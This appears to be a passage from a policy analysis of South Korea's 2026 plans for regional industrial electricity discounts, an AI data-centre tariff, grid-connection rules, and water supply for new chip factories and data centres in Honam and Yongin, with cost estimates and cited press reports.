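A law on distributed energy has allowed regional electricity prices since June 2024 but did not specify the details, Asia Business Daily reported. In February 2026 the ministry presented regional pricing as a way to get companies to leave the capital region, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't weighs tiered electricity pricing to reverse business clustering around capital* (2026).

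Kim Sung-whan told the president on 4 August that the ministry would divide the country into four types of region. The leading option was already to cut provincial prices and leave Seoul's unchanged, according to 김 (2026) in *산업용 전기요금 지역별로 4단계 차등화”… 비수도권 인하·수도권 유지 유력*. The ministry and KEPCO published a full draft at a public hearing on 26 August. It adds a "regional adjustment charge" to industrial bills, according to 주 (2026) in *산업용 지역 전기요금 최대 10% 인하…지역별 조정 요금 신설*.

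| Zone | Largest cut (won per kWh) | Share of the 2025 average price |
|---|---|---|
| Southern capital region | 0 to about 1 | Under 1% |
| Northern capital region, including Incheon | 10 | 5.5% |
| Central region, including Gangwon and Chungcheong | 15 | 8% |
| Southern region, including Honam and the southeast | 18 | 10% |

The ministry used transmission congestion to set the boundary between the capital region and the rest of the country, then divided each side by how power flows and who uses it. It also plans four tiers based on how disadvantaged an area is and whether its industries are in crisis. Combining the zones and tiers gives 11 price regions. Jeju is excluded because its island grid works differently.

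Because of the tiers, few places may get the full 18 won. The smallest cut outside the capital region would be about 5%, according to *비수도권 기업 전기요금 5~10% 깎아준다…수도권 북부도 '최대 5%'* (최, 2026). Gwangju is a city of well over a million people, so its chip factories could get a smaller discount than a poor rural county nearby.

A gap of 18 won roughly matches the cost of transmission, since it lies between the 10 and 24 won in the example. However, besides transmission costs, the ministry also considered how much of its own power each zone generates and how much help the zone's economy needs.

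The tariff was still a proposal on 26 October, according to *지방 전기료 낮추자 민간발전사 '불똥'···매출 6600억 하락 우려* (고, 2026). The government still had to settle the final design, issue an official notice and change KEPCO's terms of supply, all by the end of 2026.

### Who would pay for the discounts

Money Today (2026) reports that industry would save about 2.8 trillion won a year. That is more than five times the new capital KEPCO gets from the 2027 budget. Prices near Seoul would barely change, so no surcharge there would offset the cuts elsewhere.

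The ministry wants to limit KEPCO's losses with state funding and regional prices in the wholesale market, where KEPCO buys its power. 뉴스토마토's *메가특구 속도전에…산업용 전기료 '최대 10%↓'* (2026) reports that the government also hopes to introduce regional wholesale prices by the end of the year. If the wholesale price outside the capital region fell by 10.6 won, 17 private generating companies would lose about 660 billion won a year in revenue, according to 고. Companies that borrowed against the old price would be hit hardest, so there are calls for a transition period.

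Even then, the private companies would cover less than a quarter of the 2.8 trillion won. The rest has to come from the state budget, more debt or other customers, because paying KEPCO's own generating subsidiaries less helps the parent company but leaves the group no better off.

If KEPCO recovered the whole 2.8 trillion won from customers outside industry, who buy roughly 260 TWh a year, it would have to charge them about 11 won more per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 300 kilowatt-hours a month would pay an extra 3,200 won a month. Nobody has proposed this, and in June Kim played down the prospect of further price rises, according to 경향신문. But households get no discount under the draft, so at best their bills would stay the same.

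### A 100 MW data centre near Seoul and in Honam

A data centre with a 100 MW connection and a 75% load factor uses 657 million kilowatt-hours a year. The August draft applies only to industrial customers, so the data centre would apparently pay the general rate wherever it was. The last two rows show what it would pay under the draft if the government moved data centres to the industrial rate.

| Case | Price (won per kWh) | Yearly bill (billion won) |
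|---|---|---|
| Present general rate, anywhere | 173.0 | 114 |
| Proposed industrial rate, southern capital region | 181.9 | 120 |
| Proposed industrial rate, Honam with the full discount | 163.9 | 108 |

The proposed gap is worth 11.8 billion won a year. But the data centre would save only 6 billion won in Honam compared with what it pays now, because the industrial rate starts from a higher average. These figures are based on averages for whole customer groups, so a site that runs day and night might pay somewhat more or less.

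Money Today's *South Korea's semiconductor industry in the Honam region expected to save* (2026) estimates that chip factories could save up to 1 trillion won. That figure is consistent with applying the full discount to 6.3 GW of demand running at full power all year. At a load factor of 80%, the saving would be about 0.8 trillion won.

### The data-centre tariff

On 29 June, the government announced a separate electricity tariff for AI data centres together with the mega-projects, and in August it confirmed that the tariff would start in 2026. By 29 September it hadn't said how large a data centre must be to qualify, how any discount would work or how long it would last, and no hearing was scheduled, according to 서. Cho Kyung-tae, a People Power Party lawmaker, complained that foreign technology companies can't compare South Korea with other Asian countries without a price. For a 1 GW data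 centre running at full power all year, each one-won change in the price per kilowatt-hour changes the annual bill by 8.76 billion won.

Kim said on 26 October that the tariff wouldn't raise anybody else's bill, 이데일리 reported. A discount below the cost of supply leaves a loss that someone else has to cover, so to keep that promise the tariff could be lower only where data centres are cheaper to serve, for example because they need no new power line.

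At a seminar on 29 September, Park Chan-kook of Hankuk University of Foreign Studies pointed out that data centres usually sign contracts for 10 to 20 years, but power plants and lines last 30 to 50, iNews24 reported. After 15 years of ordinary payments, KEPCO would still owe almost 2 trillion of the 2.5 trillion won for the line in the earlier example. To recover the full cost in that time, it would have to charge 225 billion won a year instead of 126 billion, or about 17 won per kilowatt-hour. That would cancel nearly all of the largest regional discount.

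Park thinks data-centre companies should at least pay for equipment that only they use. Shin Dong-hyun of the Korea Energy Economics Institute would go further and change the pricing rules so that whoever makes a grid upgrade necessary pays a reasonable share of its cost. Shin also wants to attract data centres to Honam and the southeast with tax relief, lower connection charges and free standby power. Shin's two proposals are compatible if the lower charges apply only where the grid has spare capacity. Otherwise, the incentives would offset the money collected under the pricing rule.

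### Cheaper daytime power and direct contracts

In April the government changed how industrial electricity prices vary by time of day. The ministry's February plan was to charge less during the day, when solar power is plentiful, and more in the evening and at night, according to Asia Business Daily (2026). A factory that can move work to midday saves money, but a site with a constant load may not. For example, if the price falls by 10 won for eight hours and rises by 5 won for the other sixteen, the site's daily bill stays the same.

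A data centre could install batteries, charge them at noon and use them at night. At 200,000 won per kilowatt-hour of storage and 5% interest, a battery that lasts 15 years and cycles once a day costs about 53 won for each kilowatt-hour it delivers. Losses add perhaps another 15 won. Batteries would therefore pay for themselves only if the data-centre tariff were nearly 70 won per kilowatt-hour higher at night than at noon.

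Large companies can also buy power directly from a solar or wind farm, as SK hynix is doing in Haenam. The buyer agrees a price with the farm, pays KEPCO for using the grid and buys the rest of its electricity from KEPCO. These contracts help a company show foreign customers that its power is renewable, but the planned tariff changes could make them less attractive. If solar power costs 150 won and the grid fee is 25 won, the total of 175 won is 7 won less than the industrial price near Seoul, but 11 won more than KEPCO's price in Honam with the full discount. Cheaper daytime rates make solar contracts even less competitive, because they replace KEPCO's power during the hours when it is cheapest.

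The discount could therefore discourage new solar contracts in the region with the most solar power. The ministry could avoid this by applying the regional adjustment to the grid fee as well. Special zones for distributed energy are another option. According to the IEA's *Designation Plan for Distributed Energy Special Zones*, companies there can trade electricity directly and use region-specific tariffs. South Jeolla, Haenam's province, was among the first zones.

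### Special rules for data centres

The government also uses permits to influence where data centres go. A special act on AI data centres takes effect in March 2027. The science ministry will then collect all of a project's permit applications and process them with the other agencies within 150 days, iNews24 reported.

The rules near Seoul became stricter on 16 November. A data centre there now needs 75 points out of 100 in the grid impact assessment, while other large users need 70. According to the Electronic Times, the technical part is worth 55 points, of which 45 depend on whether the local grid has spare power and how hard it would be to provide more. The other 45 of the 100 points cover matters such as how much of its own power the region generates and what the project does for the economy.

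Bonuses and penalties favour the provinces. A site outside the capital region gets 5 extra points, and assessors can add or subtract up to 15 depending on whether a project spreads demand more evenly. Together with the higher pass mark, these adjustments could put a data centre near Seoul 40 points behind an otherwise identical one in Honam. Data-centre companies object that the stricter standard singles out their industry. Their objection is reasonable, since a factory with the same constant load strains the grid just as much.

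The new standard also covers projects that had applied but were still waiting for a result. Developers can no longer transfer a favourable result to another company, which should discourage those who apply only to sell a site at a higher price. Telecompaper's *Korea tightens power grid rules for Seoul data centres, eases regional development* reports exemptions and faster approval for AI data centres outside the capital region.

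### Who sets prices, and what a regulator could change

KEPCO currently proposes changes to its prices, and the climate ministry approves them after consulting the finance ministry. An Electricity Regulatory Commission reviews the proposals, but it is part of the climate ministry. The climate minister, who promised data centres a special tariff, therefore also has the final say on its price.

Politics has often influenced electricity prices more than costs have. In October 2024 the government raised industrial prices by an average of 9.7% but froze household prices, partly because of public anger over energy bills, Lee (2024) reported for S&P Global. KEPCO left prices unchanged for the third quarter of 2026 because of its financial troubles, although several factors pointed to a cut, according to The Korea Herald's *KEPCO to keep electricity rates frozen for Q3 amid financial troubles* (2026).

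Jung's report on the August briefing mentions a dedicated regulator but doesn't describe its powers. The regulator would presumably take over reviewing prices and perhaps setting the rules for grid access. Its independence would depend mostly on whether it could overrule the minister. A commission with its own staff and budget, fixed terms for its members and the final say on tariffs could refuse a discount that other customers would have to pay for, but one that only advised the ministry would have no more power than the present commission.

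For the regional tariff, an independent regulator could work out what it costs to deliver power to each zone and set that part of the price. Helping poorer regions is a political choice, so the government could pay for it openly from the budget. The August draft combines delivery costs and regional aid in a single charge, which makes it hard to tell how much of the 18 won is a subsidy.

### Support and complaints

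Business groups mostly support the regional tariff, under which almost nobody in industry would pay more. Financial News' *Business Community Welcomes Plan to Introduce Industrial Regional Electricity Rate System* (2026) reports support from 21 of them. Steel and petrochemical companies have the most to gain, since they use a lot of power and many of their plants are in the south. Kim said these companies had repeatedly asked for lower prices because they struggle to compete abroad. Chipmakers in Yongin are the main losers in relative terms, as the headline of 이 (2026), *호남·영남 전기료 최대 10%↓···철강·석화 '웃고' 용인 반도체는 '울고'*, suggests.

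Some power-producing regions wanted more. Busan has nuclear plants nearby, but its industry considers the cut too small and its residents won't get one, according to *'산업용 차등요금제' 공개..남부권 최대 10% 인하* (황, 2026). Gwangju's chamber of commerce had pressed for regional pricing to start quickly. Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju Chamber Says Industrial Electricity Rate "Regional Differential System" Must Be Institutionalized* discusses a discount of 10 to 15%, while the August draft caps the discount at 10%.

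The capital region no longer faces the surcharge that regional pricing originally implied. In June, 경향신문 still described a system in which areas far from power stations would pay more. Bizhankook reports criticism that discounts without surcharges distort the aim of using power where it is produced and could hurt KEPCO. A surcharge near Seoul would let KEPCO create the same price gap at a much lower cost to itself, but it would raise costs for the chip factories that the government wants to build faster.

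### Would the discount move a data centre?

A 100 MW AI data centre costs about 650 billion won a year over a ten-year life, before interest. The regional discount of 11.8 billion won a year is less than 2% of that. A one-week wait for a grid connection costs about as much as the discount saves in a year.

The discount is a larger share of costs for a company that rents out halls and power and leaves the AI chips to its tenants. If its building and cooling equipment cost 1.5 trillion won and last 20 years, or 75 billion won a year, the discount would equal about 16% of the yearly cost of the site. That is enough to affect a choice between two otherwise similar places. But its tenants would often pay the electricity bill, and they would still want a fast connection.

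Chatbot users in Seoul wouldn't notice the delay if a data centre were in Gwangju, roughly 300 km away, because a signal in an optical fibre covers that distance in 1.5 milliseconds. But a remote site may lack enough links to other networks. Chang Hye-duk, head of the data-centre company Equinix Korea, said at the September seminar that a site with plenty of power and cooling still can't serve as a hub without good connections. Training an AI model depends less on such links than answering users does. A data centre is also easier to move away from Seoul than a chip factory, because it needs far fewer specialists.

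Many developers have already looked outside the capital region. During the trial of the grid impact assessment, which began in August 2024, the Electronic Times counted 64 data-centre cases totalling 7 GW outside the region and only 28 totalling 1.9 GW inside it. Some of the 7 GW is probably speculative, but none of it can be explained by the regional discount, which didn't exist yet. Access to the grid is a more likely reason.

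Prices in the draft tariff don't always reflect how easily a company can connect to the grid. Incheon would get a discount of up to 10 won, although all 24 applications PwC Korea lists there failed the assessment. Ulsan and Haenam are both in the southern zone, so the zones alone give a company no reason to prefer one, even if it could connect there years earlier.

Much of the 2.8 trillion won would go to steelworks and petrochemical plants that are already in the south and won't move. That may be worthwhile if it keeps them open, but it's an expensive way to attract data centres. The same sum would pay for a 2 GW transmission line every year, if KEPCO could get the permits.

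## Water for chip factories and data centres

The August plan covers water as well as electricity because chip factories and data centres need both in the same places and by the same dates. With enough electricity, companies can also draw less fresh water by purifying sewage, desalinating seawater or cooling servers without evaporation.

### How much water each kind of site uses

A chip factory rinses its silicon wafers after almost every production step. Even traces of dust or salt can ruin a circuit, so the factory uses ultrapure water, which contains almost nothing but water. River water therefore needs extensive treatment before the factory can use it (서울신문, *버려지는 물 모으면 하루 100만t 확보…반도체용 ‘초순수’ 정비 시스템 필수적*, 2026). The government assumes that each new factory will need 150,000 to 200,000 tonnes of water a day (Nam, *Drought risk missing in water supply plan for new chip cluster*, 2026).

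Data centres need water mainly for cooling. Many evaporate it in cooling towers, because evaporation carries away a lot of heat. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat this way evaporates about 1.5 litres. The operator also has to drain and replace some of the remaining water before salts build up, which brings the total to about 2 litres. A 1 GW data centre with a load factor of 75% would use:

18 million kWh a day × 2 litres = 36,000 tonnes a day

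If all 18.4 GW of announced data centres cooled only by evaporation, they would need about 660,000 tonnes of water a day, or about 36,000 tonnes per gigawatt. The Honam chip complex would use nearly three times as much for each gigawatt of its power demand, about 103,000 tonnes a day. The new chip factories are expected to need 2.15 million tonnes a day.

However, chip factories return most of their water. Samsung's water accounts show that its Korean sites took in 158.2 million tonnes in 2025, or about 433,000 a day, and discharged 127.1 million after use. They consumed only about a fifth. At the same rate, the new chip factories would consume about 430,000 tonnes a day, while the data centres would evaporate about 500,000. The data centre figure is an upper limit, because operators can use cold outside air in winter and many new sites evaporate little water. The chip factories would need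 most of the pipe and reservoir capacity, while the amount of water the data centres permanently remove from rivers would depend on how they are cooled.

### Saving water or electricity in a data centre

A data centre can avoid evaporating water by blowing outside air over sealed pipes. On a hot day the air isn't cold enough for conventional cooling, so compressors work harder.

A site that has to remove 100 MW of heat on a summer afternoon might need 17 MW for its compressors with evaporative cooling and 25 MW with dry cooling. Each hour, dry cooling would save about 200 tonnes of water but use an extra 8 MWh of electricity, or roughly 40 kWh for each tonne saved. Desalinating a tonne of seawater typically takes 3 to 4 kWh, so on such a day, supplying cooling towers with recycled or even desalinated water would use much less electricity than switching to dry cooling. Dry cooling would also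 add to electricity demand on the hot days when the Korean grid is already close to its peak.

Newer AI servers can use less water and electricity for cooling. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips can cool them even when it is 40 °C or warmer, so outside air can cool the liquid without compressors on most Korean summer days. Other equipment in the building still needs cooler air. The government could reasonably ask data centres in dry areas to use this method, especially since most of them don't exist yet.

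### Where the figure of 2.15 million tonnes comes from

The figure of 2.15 million tonnes of water a day combines two government forecasts, 1.5 million for Yongin and 650,000 for Honam. 권 (2026), in *"반도체는 전력만 있으면 끝?"…삼성·SK, 이번엔 '물 215만톤'이 과제*, reports both from a National Assembly forum on 31 August, where the climate ministry's director for water use spoke. 정 found that the chip factories would need more water than Honam's entire tap water use, but this comparison is misleading because 70% of the water is for Yongin, near Seoul.

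The four new factories and their suppliers in Honam would still use about a third more water than Gwangju, a city of 1.4 million people. Bae Young-dae, a planning director at the state water company K-water, told the forum that Gwangju uses just under 500,000 tonnes a day.

Samsung and SK hynix took in a combined total of roughly 650,000 tonnes of water a day at all their existing Korean sites, as much as the government expects the Honam complex alone to need. *1년 만에 뒤바뀐 '물 부족' 진단* (손, 2026) concludes that the forecasts may be far too high and notes that the government hasn't published its calculations. New factories are much bigger than most old ones, so past use is an imperfect guide to future demand. But water forecasts, like electricity forecasts, may be too high because the companies gain from reserving more than they need.

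The forecast could also be too low. Four factories using 200,000 tonnes each would need 800,000 tonnes. Gwangju has talked of expanding to nine factories, though the companies haven't agreed to this. At the planned average, nine would need almost 1.5 million tonnes, more than the 1.06 million that the ministry says it could obtain in the region (김 (2026), in *정부, ‘호남 반도체 산단’ 용수 확보 세부방안 공개*).

### Linking the dams in Honam

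On 30 June, the day after the government announced the mega-projects, the ministry published its plan to supply Honam with water from five dams. 황 (2026) warns in *반도체 공장에 보낼 물, 댐에서만 찾을 수 있나* against assuming that all of this water is already available.

| Dam | Tonnes a day | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Dongbok, existing spare water | 50,000 | New pipes |
| Juam and Jangheung | 150,000 | New pipes |
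| Boseong River | 100,000 | The dam gives up water it uses for hydropower |
| Naju | 100,000 | Farmers switch to water from the Yeongsan River |
| Dongbok, new storage | 250,000 | A much larger dam |

Only 200,000 tonnes of water a day is spare, enough for one factory. Adding water from the Boseong River dam would nearly supply a second. The hydropower lost by diverting it would hardly matter, because even if the water now falls 100 metres through the turbines, it generates only about 1 MW on average, while the chip complex is supposed to draw up to 6.3 GW.

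The ministry first planned to raise Dongbok Dam by 15 metres. In October 2026 it was considering a new concrete dam 400 to 500 metres downstream instead, for safety reasons. This would add 300 billion won and bring the cost to more than 800 billion, according to 서울신문's *호남 반도체 클러스터 물공급 동복댐, ‘안전 고려’ 3000억원 추가 투입* (2026). Because the dam's location was still undecided in October, its reservoir will probably not be full when the first factory starts mass production, which is due in June 2030. The later factories therefore depend on the dam more than the first.

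On 25 August, the cabinet exempted the water project from a preliminary feasibility study to save time (Hwang 2026, *Gwangju Metropolitan City Welcomes Approval of Exemption from Feasibility Study*). The study might have shown whether the new dam, the expensive part of the project, is worthwhile if the companies build only two factories.

### The supply for Yongin

Yongin needs 1.5 million tonnes of water a day, more than twice as much as Honam. One project is to supply 1.07 million tonnes of that from the Soyanggang and Chungju dams, the Hwacheon hydropower dam and treated wastewater. The government brought forward the first 310,000 tonnes a day from January 2031 to May 2029, 황 reports, and the other 760,000 should follow from July 2034.

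The Gyeonggi Research Institute, which works for the province around Seoul, is more pessimistic. In 2024 it said that the Paldang reservoir had no more water to spare and that the institute could find only about 770,000 tonnes a day for the chip cluster from Paldang and further upstream. 손 compares this with the 1.34 million tonnes a day of additional supply planned, which leaves 570,000 tonnes without a secure source. The institute also considers Hwacheon risky for geopolitical reasons, presumably because its river rises in North Korea, where another dam can hold back the water.

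A water shortage would affect many people outside Yongin. The Paldang intake supplied 4.49 million tonnes a day to 24 municipalities in early 2024, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *South Korea acts over water supply*. The chip cluster's full demand equals a third of that amount.

Better contracts might free some water without new dams. The Korea Environment Institute, a state research body, found that customers' contracts for dam water exceed their use by an average of 1.058 billion tonnes a year. That is 2.9 million tonnes a day, more than all the new chip factories need. The institute recommends changing how the government manages contracts and prices before developing new sources. The unused water is spread across the country, though, and some customers may be keeping it for dry years. A reservation fee would help identify which customers need it, as a deposit would for grid connections.

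### Wastewater, underground dams and desalination

The August plan also includes three sources that don't depend on new reservoirs. The electricity figures below are typical engineering values.

| Source | Possible supply (tonnes a day) | Electricity per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Linked dams | 650,000 in Honam | About 0.4 kWh for each 100 metres of lift |
| Treated wastewater | 300,000 under review in Gwangju | 1 to 1.5 kWh |
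| Underground dams | 20,000 in a plan for Gwangyang Bay | 0.2 to 0.5 kWh |
| Mobile desalination | Hundreds to a few thousand per unit | 3 to 5 kWh |

Wastewater is the most promising of the three. A reuse plant filters treated sewage and presses it through membranes that hold back salts. One in Cheongju already makes 35,000 tonnes of reclaimed water a day and sends 29,400 of them to SK hynix, 권 reports. Sewage is also a fairly steady source, because households keep producing it during a drought.

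The Gwangju proposal would be almost nine times as large. If the membranes recover three-quarters of the water, supplying 300,000 tonnes a day would take 400,000 tonnes of sewage, most of what the city produces. The other 100,000 tonnes would be a salty concentrate that someone has to clean or dispose of. 황 lists this disposal, water quality and the division of costs among the problems that will determine whether reuse succeeds. Kim Seong-jun of Konkuk University said at the August forum that Samsung and SK hynix should share in the extra purification. That seems fair, since they would be the main customers.

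An underground dam is a wall across a layer of sand or gravel that carries groundwater. Water collects behind the wall and wells pump it out. Little of the water evaporates and the dam doesn't flood villages, but few places have suitable ground and the yield is usually small. In the industrial area around Gwangyang Bay, planners expect 20,000 tonnes a day from underground dams and 70,000 from treated sewage, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yeosu and Gwangyang Industrial Complexes Have No Water Shortage Concerns*. *South Korea's Gwangju chip hub faces looming water crunch* (Chiang, 2026) reports that experts have also recommended underground storage for the Gwangju chip complex. Storage on the scale planned in Gwangyang would meet 3% of the chip complex's needs.

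Desalination plants use membranes similar to those in wastewater plants, but seawater needs much higher pressure. Units on trucks or barges can supply an island or small town during a drought, but the Honam complex would need hundreds of them. A large permanent plant could supply more. Desalinating all 650,000 tonnes a day at 3.5 kWh per tonne would take about 95 MW, or 2% of the electricity the complex is likely to use. The main obstacles would be paying for the plant, piping the water from the coast and disposing of the brine.

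According to Jung's account of the August briefing, the ministry gave no quantities or completion dates for underground dams or mobile desalination. The proposed 300,000 tonnes of recycled water in Gwangju had no firm date either, so the first factories can realistically choose only among existing dams.

### What happens in a drought

President Lee said in June that Honam has as much water as other regions but governments had managed the region for decades as farming country, according to the Electronic Times. Kim Sung-whan said seven dams in the region store about 1.5 billion tonnes of water and can supply 3.37 million tonnes a day for all purposes (김 (2026), in *'호남 반도체 물 부족' 논란에⋯기후장관 "하루 100만톤 확보 가능"*).

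At the daily supply rate, full dams would last about 445 days without any rain, but half-full dams would last only about 220. The drought that struck Honam in 2022 lasted 281 days, and Gwangju and South Jeolla came close to rationing water. Some rain falls even in a drought, so the dams wouldn't empty quite that fast, but the margin is small.

The outlook in the government's national water plan is also less optimistic than Lee's. Nam reports that the plan forecasts a shortage of 78.4 million tonnes a year in Honam's main river basins during a once-in-50-years drought. The chip complex would need 237 million tonnes a year, but it would add less than that to the shortage because some of the water would come from new storage and the factories would return most of what they use. Still, 손 reports that a 2023 audit found the plan understated future shortages because it left out climate change.

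손 also points out that the ministry changed its message within a year. It first said that existing reservoirs couldn't cope with extreme drought and new demand, when it wanted to build 14 dams, and later said there was enough water for the mega-projects. On 27 August it announced that it would build five of those dams for about 1.7 trillion won. According to *‘3대 메가’ 물 수요에 尹정부 기후대응댐 5곳 부활* (김, 2026), the five dams would store nearly 150 million tonnes of water and supply 260,000 tonnes a day.

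Kim said in August that the plan's water measures would strengthen resilience to both droughts and floods. They would improve drought resilience only if the new supply exceeds the new demand, and the five dams would provide only an eighth of what the chip factories need. Recycled water would help more because it doesn't depend on rain. Recycling and desalination don't reduce flooding. Larger dams can, but only if operators leave part of the reservoir empty before the summer rains, which leaves less room to store water for chip factories.

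### Farmers, residents and the Seomjin River

The most complicated exchange is at Naju Dam. The dam is one of four reservoirs that together irrigate about 30,000 hectares, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Rural Community Corporation Jeonnam Headquarters Begins Water Release*. The ministry wants to pump water from the nearby Yeongsan River to some of the fields and send 100,000 tonnes of dam water a day to the chip factories. It has promised new pumps and pipes and says it will consult farmers.

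Lee Hyun-jung, who heads a green policy group, asks whether the government expects farmers to use water that isn't even fit for irrigation. Water quality in the Yeongsan River fell to grade 6, the worst on the official scale, at one point in 2025. Gwangju's recycling plan could make the exchange harder, because the river receives the city's treated sewage and would carry less water if the chip factories took that sewage. The factories would presumably discharge most of the water, so farmers would depend on how well the factories clean it. The ministry should improve the river before it diverts the dam water, because farmers can't wait a season for a delayed pump or treatment plant.

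At Dongbok, Kim Jong-pil of the Gwangju Federation for Environmental Movement objects that the project would double the reservoir, flood fertile farmland, villages, roads and protected natural sites, and turn the city's drinking-water reservoir into a reserve for chip companies. Shin Jeong-hun, a governing-party lawmaker, wants the complex built quickly but has asked for residents' consent and for new homes and jobs for those who have to move, iNews24 reported.

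In the newest dispute, residents and civic groups from Hadong, near the mouth of the Seomjin River, demanded on 3 December that the government stop a study on water for Honam's chip and AI projects and consult them first (최 (2026), in *반도체 클러스터 용수 공급 계획에 하동 섬진강 하류 주민 우려*). When the river is low, seawater flows up it. The groups say the salt kills the river's clams and damages crops, according to the regional broadcaster KNN.

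The government says the new supply won't reduce the flow downstream. The groups reply that the flow is already too low. About 900 million tonnes of water left the Seomjin basin for other areas in 2023. The Dongbok, Juam and Boseong River dams are all in that basin, and the chip plan would take about 450,000 tonnes a day from them, or 164 million a year. The factories would return most of their water to the Yeongsan River, which wouldn't help the clams in Hadong. The effect on the Seomjin depends on when operators fill the new dam at Dongbok. If it stored only floodwater, the river might lose little during dry months.

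The Hadong groups want the study to set out how the factories would cut their intake if the river needs more water. The Korean Federation for Environmental Movement also complains that the ministry hasn't explained how it would divide water in a drought. The ministry says it could find another 410,000 tonnes a day in an emergency, but that water would come from the same region and be subject to the same drought. An industry official quoted by Nam accepts that factories can't take priority over drinking water. If the government wrote that into the supply contracts, Samsung and SK hynix would have a good reason to pay for recycled water before the next drought.
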